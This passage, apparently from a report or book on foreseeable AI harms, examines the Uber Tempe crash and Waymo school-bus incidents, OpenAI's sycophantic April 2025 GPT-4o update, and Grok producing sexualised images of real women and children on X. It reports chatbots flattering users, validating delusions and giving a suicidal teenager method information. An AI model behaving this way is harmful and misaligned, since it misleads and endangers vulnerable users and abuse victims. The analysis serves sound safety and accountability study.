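| The sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact | Yes, and it would have counted as a success |
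| The classification kept changing and never became "pedestrian" | Yes, if the recordings included someone pushing a bicycle |
| Each change erased her earlier positions | No, this happened in path prediction |
| The software did not expect people to cross away from crossings | No, this was also in path prediction |
| The software held back and limited emergency braking | No |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | No |
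| One person supervised the car, and she was looking down | No |

Even the second result might not have worried anyone, because a test that scores each moment separately could count "bicycle" as nearly correct for a woman pushing a bicycle. The changes became dangerous because of how the rest of the software handled them. With another year of work on the model, engineers could have made such errors rarer, but the NTSB considered some errors inevitable in a system under development and concluded that safety depended on other layers of protection.

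A test of the whole car on a closed track, with a dummy crossing in the dark, could have exposed the problems with path prediction and braking. It would have revealed much less about the operator, because a driver who knows she is in a safety test will probably watch the road, whether or not she would still do so on her seventy-third trip around the same route.

### Changes after the crash

Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and at no more than 25 mph. Its software now accounted for people crossing anywhere, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Engineers removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact. They also changed the frequency of Uber's radars, which resolved the conflict that had justified disabling Volvo's emergency braking and allowed it to stay on.

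Uber again put two people in each car, and a camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The company also set up an independent safety department. When Uber reran the Tempe crash in simulation with its newer software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber made several changes at once, so the simulation does not show which mattered most.

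Outside Uber, the industry was moving towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In 2019 the standards organisation UL and the company Edge Case Research were completing UL 4600, a standard for building safety cases for self-driving vehicles. It covers risk analysis, the design process and evidence that the automation works. To make a safety case for the Tempe car, Uber would have had to explain why one operator was enough to make up for the restricted automatic braking. But UL 4600 dealt mainly with finished vehicles, and the NTSB did not expect it to give full guidance on testing unfinished ones.

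The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), already invited developers to submit descriptions of their safety measures. By the time of the NTSB's report, only 16 had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended requiring these submissions and having NHTSA evaluate them.

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In January 2026 a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and hit the child, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press, and Waymo reported minor injuries. But a duty to report crashes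 does not cover cars that endanger children without hitting them, as Waymo's were doing in other cities.

### A driverless taxi and a school bus

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car with no safety operator inside stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. The following month NHTSA wrote to Waymo about 19 similar incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school.

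Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend its service and said its software fixes were sufficient. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that its cars had stopped for buses but started moving again while the lights were still on or the stop arm was still out. Every affected car had already received the new software.

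On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Other vehicles passed the bus, which prompted the car to send a message to a remote human assistant: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

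The incident only partly resembles the Tempe crash. Waymo's car detected a possible hazard, stopped, and requested help, while Uber's car did none of these. But a person was again the final safeguard, and nothing prevented the car from acting on that person's mistake. It is not clear why the assistant answered wrongly. The NTSB is investigating, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

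The recall may not have worked either. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The regulator has not reached a conclusion. Human drivers also break school bus laws, 42 million times a year by an estimate cited in Education Week (2026). Without comparable rates per bus encountered, we can't tell from that figure whether Waymo's cars are better or worse.

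Monitoring, at least, has improved since 2018. School bus cameras recorded the Waymo incidents, the school district counted them, and federal investigators stepped in, even though Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions with buses or children. In Tempe, Uber left the recordings that could have revealed the danger mostly unwatched until after the pedestrian's death.

### The earliest warning

Uber's engineers could have foreseen the harm when they designed the path prediction, before the car drove on a public road. It was common knowledge that pedestrians cross away from crossings. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, pointed out that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections, and called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable". Uber's own trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for people crossing in the wrong place, a situation that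 the company's software did not account for.

Uber could have foreseen the danger of relying on one operator by autumn 2017 at the latest, when managers removed the second person. Research on automation complacency was decades old, and SAE, an engineering standards body, had published guidance on training and supervising test operators in 2015. Uber also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it only occasionally checked the videos from its cars. It dismissed nine and retrained the others, but kept using a single operator in each car.

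Uber's system was still in the testing stage of its lifecycle, but it was already operating around pedestrians in Tempe. The time to assess what it might do to them was therefore before the first test drive on a public road.

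## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was completed.

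Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts justify. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had not intended these effects, and said they raised concerns about mental health.

OpenAI explained the episode twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some details of what happened inside the company come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

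### How users' approval entered the training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Post-training then turns it into something people can talk to. Engineers start by training the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Engineers choose how much weight each signal gets.

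OpenAI's April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

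A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are only two signals, the primary one, *q*, and the thumbs signal, *u*, and that *w* is the weight of the primary one. The total reward for a response is

*R* = *wq* + (1 − *w*)*u*

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank reply scores *q* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.5, while a flattering reply scores *q* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.9. If *w*, the weight on *q*, is 0.8, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.58. At 0.6 it is still ahead, by 0.68 to 0.66. At 0.5 the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, and training starts to favour flattery even though nobody has asked for it. Several small changes can therefore each look harmless but together make the flattering reply score higher. OpenAI's real mixture has more signals, and neither account gives their weights.

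It isn't entirely clear how new the thumbs signal was. OpenAI's first account describes such ratings as an ordinary part of its training, while its second describes them as an addition in this update. In the commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, software developer Willison (2025) expressed surprise that OpenAI had collected these ratings for a couple of years but apparently not used them this way before.

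Whichever is right, OpenAI wanted helpful replies but rewarded approval, which is easier to record. This resembles the substitution in the care-management score. Approval usually goes along with helpfulness, but not when someone needs to hear that they are wrong.

### What the release review measured

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, but according to OpenAI, they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

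The safety evaluations had a different gap. Those that could block a release focused on malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack, and OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about topics like suicide and health. But the April model's failures typically involved ordinary users who meant no harm and might not mention anything that sounded dangerous.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The results were again good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. But the trial measured approval, which was part of what the engineers had trained the model to produce. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked, much as the care-management model passed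 a test of how well it predicted cost. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the update.

A small trial is also bad at detecting rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Among 10,000 trial users, that would be seven people. If a new version raised the number by a third, the trial would contain two or three extra cases, which could easily be chance. OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress, so nobody was counting these cases anyway.

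The only warning came from OpenAI's staff. Experienced employees talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more precise than OpenAI's account suggests.

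No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to support their impression. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not made that research part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI had to weigh a few subjective warnings against good test results and a successful trial. It released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since a company that stopped for every vague misgiving would release very little. But OpenAI could have investigated the misgiving by giving the old and new versions a few hundred bad plans and counting how often each endorsed them, which would probably have taken days at most.

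### The rollback and OpenAI's promises

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored users' reactions over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

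OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it also flattered users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version dated from late March. They also report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Restoring an even earlier version would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a less validating default model, GPT-5.

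The company promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, as possible reasons to block a release, even when trial results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its offline evaluations and user trials.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
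- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several personalities. The first change addresses a weakness of the April trial, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, even over months. Letting users choose a personality may not reduce flattery at all, because many people seem to want to be flattered.

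### Experiments on flattering models

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies on both requests for advice and descriptions of harmful or dishonest behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

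In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that did not flatter. After eight rounds, those who used the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, so a user trial like OpenAI's would have favoured the flattering model.

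In related experiments, the researchers gave people written replies to imaginary disputes and varied how warm and human the replies sounded. Tone made no significant difference to people's judgement of who was right, so developers are unlikely to solve the problem just by making a chatbot sound less warm.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering model, others did so with a neutral or a challenging one, and a control group used no model. At the end, users of the flattering model rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 among users of the neutral one. The difference was small, and users of the flattering model did not spend less time with other people. But OpenAI could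 not have detected such a difference from its trial metrics (ratings, preferences and usage), because it concerns people's lives outside the chatbot.

In another experiment by the same team, 500 people tried all three kinds of model without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering model. They more often said that their chosen model understood them best, while those who chose the challenging model more often praised its objectivity.

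These experiments measured attitudes and intentions in mostly ordinary situations. Researchers can't ethically assign people with psychosis to months of flattery, so evidence of severe harm comes mainly from individual cases and conversation records.

### Users in crisis

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a California teenager who began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025 and took his life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him information about a method. The Times reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, do not attribute his death, or any other, to the 25 April update.

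Conversation records show how flattery can accompany a growing delusion. *DelusionEval*, a test discussed below, draws on 391,562 messages from users who reported psychological harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed such records and found that the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for example by saying an idea was worth billions. The people in these records had come forward because something went wrong, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary conversations.

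A user also does not have to be gullible to be misled. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. This user can still become confident of something false, even if the chatbot presents only true facts, because the chatbot selects facts that support what the user already suspects. For instance, if someone fears that a neighbour is spying on them, the chatbot might mention every odd coincidence and leave out the innocent explanations. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens to real people.

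OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis. The last column below applies these estimates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
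| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and the estimates are rough. OpenAI pointed out that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that the company might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

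The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many in distress. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who used it differently, or follow the same people as the model changed. OpenAI's estimates do show that a small change in how the model responds to distress can affect hundreds of thousands of people a week.

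### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against the company, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. By 1 December, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

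These are allegations, and the court must still decide which law applies. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the strict rules on defective products. The families argue that ChatGPT is a product, and that design choices such as putting emotional intimacy before safety are defects.

The lawsuits cover much more than the April 2025 update. One, reported by Focal News, concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew the update. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when the boy wrote about suicide.

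A separate case in federal court concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He rejected OpenAI's argument that the case should be dismissed because the family had already filed another suit in state court, but did not decide whether the chatbot contributed to the deaths.

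State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight other states did on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

### Tests of newer models

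OpenAI now measures part of this problem before release. It had long tested models on suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. In its automated tests of difficult conversations, the October version of GPT-5 behaved as desired in 92% of cases involving psychosis, mania or delusions, up from 27% for the August version. The rate rose from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance and from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm.

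Those are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote both the tests and the definition of desired behaviour. Clinicians who compared responses for the company found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases.

Results from an outside test are more mixed. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used another model to judge whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours.

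GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3% of cases, while OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%. Sycophantic behaviours fell from 35.5% to about 21%, which was also roughly the rate for the older GPT-4 Turbo, so OpenAI's models had become more flattering before they improved. Other companies' models varied widely, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behaviours in 64.1% of cases. Every model showed at least some of the behaviours.

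When the researchers lengthened conversations by adding 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and later estimated that its newest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. The two results come from different tests with different standards, so they don't directly contradict each other. People in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours a day, so a test with short prompts will tend to make a model look safer for them than it is.

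In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests, including conversations where the danger emerged from context rather than an explicit request. This result is relevant to users in crisis, but it doesn't measure flattery, because a model could respond well to every mention of suicide and still tell a user with a delusion that they are a genius.

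### When OpenAI could have foreseen the harm

OpenAI could have foreseen the flattery during training, when its engineers gave users' approval more weight. A researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged the behaviour, and its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The engineers could not have known how strong the effect would be, but they had reason to measure it before releasing the model.

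The danger to vulnerable people was foreseeable even earlier. In 2020 OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and some distressed users said they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was speaking about such chatbots in general, not the April update.

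OpenAI has said that it was slow to recognise how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier. That may explain why the release tests did not cover such use, but the company also had newer evidence. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people's daily use of ChatGPT and found that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study did not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more, but it gave OpenAI a reason to be suspicious of a trial that measured success partly by whether people came back every day.

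In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders also received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. By the time OpenAI decided on the April update, its leaders had both these emails and the testers' misgivings, and they had the authority to postpone the release.

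## Sexualised images made with Grok on X

In December 2025, all users of the social network X became able to generate and edit images with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Within weeks, people were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures, which spread on X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists celebrities and politicians among the victims, and notes that users altered ordinary photos posted online.

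xAI was the developer and X the deployer. Both were Musk companies, and xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. OpenAI's release tests had concentrated on malicious users and overlooked ordinary ones. With Grok, malicious users were the problem, so the companies didn't have to imagine an unfamiliar kind of harm.

### From launch to investigation

The dates below come mainly from AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), the UK's online safety regulator Ofcom (2026), and the European Commission's announcement as reprinted by IT-Online.

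| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | X starts building Grok into its service |
| 19 September 2025 | The European Commission asks X for information about Grok, including antisemitic content it produced in mid-2025 |
| December 2025 | All users get image generation and editing |
| Early January 2026 | A global backlash begins, and X warns users not to make illegal content |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain how it is protecting UK users |
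| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 15 January | Ofcom reports that X says it has taken measures to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens formal proceedings |

After X's warning, Jaruszewski (2026) reported on 7 January in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still making sexualised pictures of prominent women and of minors. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and xAI limited image generation and editing to paying users. Virginia's attorney general later argued that this restriction "simply made that generation profitable".

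The measures X announced in mid-January did not end the problem either. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. Some of those images may predate the restrictions, but The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

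The number of images is uncertain. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The figure is better read as an estimate than as a count of proven crimes, because a viewer can often judge only whether the person in a generated image appears to be a child. It also excludes images of adults, although Virginia says most of the sexualised content on X showed women.

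### What the model could do and what X added

Grok's image model could turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic, sexualised image. That ability was not new and is dangerous in any product, but X added easy access to other people's photographs, public replies and an immediate audience.

Suppose Maria posts a holiday photo on X and a stranger wants to humiliate her with a sexualised version of it. With a separate tool, he would have to find the tool, copy her photo into it, save the result and publish it from his own account. On X, he could ask Grok for the image where he found the photo, and Grok's account would publish it as a reply, where Maria's friends and colleagues might see it. Having fewer steps gave him fewer chances to lose interest or change his mind.

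These features increase both the likelihood and the severity of harm in a risk estimate. Misuse is more likely when it takes only a moment, and it is more severe because more people see the picture and some will save copies, which makes it harder to restore the victim to her earlier position. The law firm CMS similarly observes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* that embedding Grok in X brought its ability to generate deepfakes to a much wider audience.

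Grok's standing instructions were also outside the trained model, so an engineer could change them without retraining it. According to Virginia's lawsuit, reported by AsiaOne, xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content.

The number of users mattered too. Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025, and a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year. If one user in a thousand tried to make such a picture once a month, there would be 83,500 attempts. A filter that blocked 99% of them would still let 835 through, and three people would struggle to review them all and help the victims.

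Testing the image model alone would have shown that it could produce these pictures, but not how fast they would spread. The difference between what the model can produce and how its images spread also matters when fixing the problem. X's measures of 15 January concerned the Grok account on X. Virginia alleges that users could still make the same kind of image in Grok's standalone app and on its website, which had no public replies.

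### A predictable misuse

The harm can count as unintended even though some users sought it, because a company can want to allow nudity without wanting nude pictures of people who never agreed to them. xAI did want Grok to be permissive. It advertised the chatbot from the outset as willing to answer "spicy" questions that others reject, and Virginia says it later marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity.

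Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" that helped the companies push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. Vergnolle cites a March 2026 Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If a court established either claim, it would be hard to keep calling the harm unintended. At present these are an allegation and a suspicion, and the company says it does not tolerate such images.

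The companies could have predicted the misuse, whatever they wanted. "Nudification" tools, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph look naked, were already a known problem and showed that some people would make such images of others if they could. By the time Ofcom opened its investigation of X, it had fined the operator of one nudification site, although for weak age checks rather than for the images.

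Since March 2025, British law has also required platforms to protect UK users from "priority" illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Anyone working on X's legal compliance would therefore have had a list that included both.

xAI's competitors seem to have drawn the obvious conclusion. Virginia argues that most major AI developers designed their products not to produce sexualised images, so as to prevent non-consensual ones. If so, xAI knew or could easily have learned both the risk and a common remedy. That makes the users' behaviour reasonably foreseeable misuse in ISO/IEC's sense.

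However, the earlier tools were a poor guide to the scale of the harm. People have to look for a nudification site, whereas X put image editing in front of everyone who used the network. The companies could use the older sites to foresee the type of harm, but had to consider their own product to judge how far it would spread.

### The duty to assess risks before launch

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X reports 115.1 million, according to the European Commission's list of services it supervises. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and threats to the rights of children. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, and Article 42 covers reporting.

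Platforms publish these assessments once a year, but they may release a dangerous new function between assessments. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to an additional, "ad hoc" assessment. The law required X to carry one out and send it to the Commission before deploying any Grok function with a critical impact on the platform's risk profile. The Commission is investigating whether X met this duty and whether it did enough to reduce the risks.

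A tool that lets strangers alter one another's photographs, on a network that already has to keep out abuse images, almost certainly qualifies as "critical". But the platform makes that judgement first, and if it decides that a function is harmless, the regulator may not learn of the decision until people have been hurt.

Vergnolle examined three of X's annual assessment reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. She concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. She wants the Commission to make clear that platforms cannot omit integrated services as they please.

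X also took a narrow view of child protection. Its reports dealt mostly with checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. These measures do not protect a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else has posted there. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classified its spread as a "low risk item".

That rating might have been defensible while X only hosted what users uploaded. Platforms commonly detect abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones. This method cannot recognise an image that Grok has just made, so the new function created a new source of images and weakened a standard protection. An assessor could have noticed this by asking how well the existing controls would work with the new function.

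X's report for 2026 acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that it mostly treats this as a risk from content made elsewhere. That emphasis is strange, given that sexualised images were made with Grok on X itself that January.

Similarly, under the UK's Online Safety Act, a platform must update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. Ofcom officials said in January that their investigation centred on whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's image editing (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*).

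### The cases in December 2026

The Commission's case was still open on 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir described X as under investigation. As of 24 July, the Commission's enforcement list showed no preliminary findings about Grok. Ten months is not especially long for a DSA case. The Commission took nine months to reach preliminary findings against the shopping platform Temu, and another ten to fine it €200 million.

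On 3 December the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for assessing the risk inadequately and for doing too little about it. X could therefore be found in breach for a poor risk assessment as well as for poor safeguards. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

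Ofcom's investigation was also unfinished. According to Digital Policy Alert, the regulator decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, and announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled. On 14 October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. It set aside the duties concerning children's access to harmful content, without making findings on them, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts reach some pornography. Ofcom says this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

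Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the service blocked in the UK. Ofcom had issued no provisional decision against X by mid-October, but aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection law. These cases do not depend on a duty to assess risks. Virginia argues that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, including in statements about the January changes, and is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Clubic reported that SpaceX, the parent of xAI, had already estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million while preparing to go public.

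On 2 December the EU also began applying an AI Act ban on using AI to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Vergnolle questions whether another prohibition is the best answer when the Commission could vigorously enforce the DSA. However, the ban forbids an outcome, while the DSA requires a platform to look for the danger before it launches the function.

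### How X and xAI replied

X initially put the responsibility on users. In an early January statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the company threatened consequences for anyone who used Grok to make illegal content.

SpaceXSI answered the November lawsuits in similar terms. It called sexual content involving minors, real or generated, "abhorrent" and said that neither such content nor explicit images of real people made without their consent had any place on X or in Grok. The company said it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, acts against their accounts and notifies the police.

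xAI has also taken at least three users to federal court. The first case, in July, was against a South Carolina man whom the company accused of generating child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that xAI was also facing lawsuits at the time that argued the company itself was responsible for what Grok made.

A person who asks Grok for an illegal picture is responsible for that request, but the company may also be at fault for generating the picture without reasonable safeguards. Prosecutions and lawsuits come after the victim's picture has circulated. They may deter some people, but three lawsuits are a weak deterrent on a network with more than 100 million users in the EU alone.

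### Before the December launch

xAI could have foreseen the harm when it designed the image-editing function. At that stage its staff had to decide whether Grok would accept photographs of real people and how much sexual content it would allow. Nudification sites had already shown what some users would do with that combination. The designers could also have tested it cheaply, by checking with photographs of consenting adult colleagues whether Grok refused to sexualise them.

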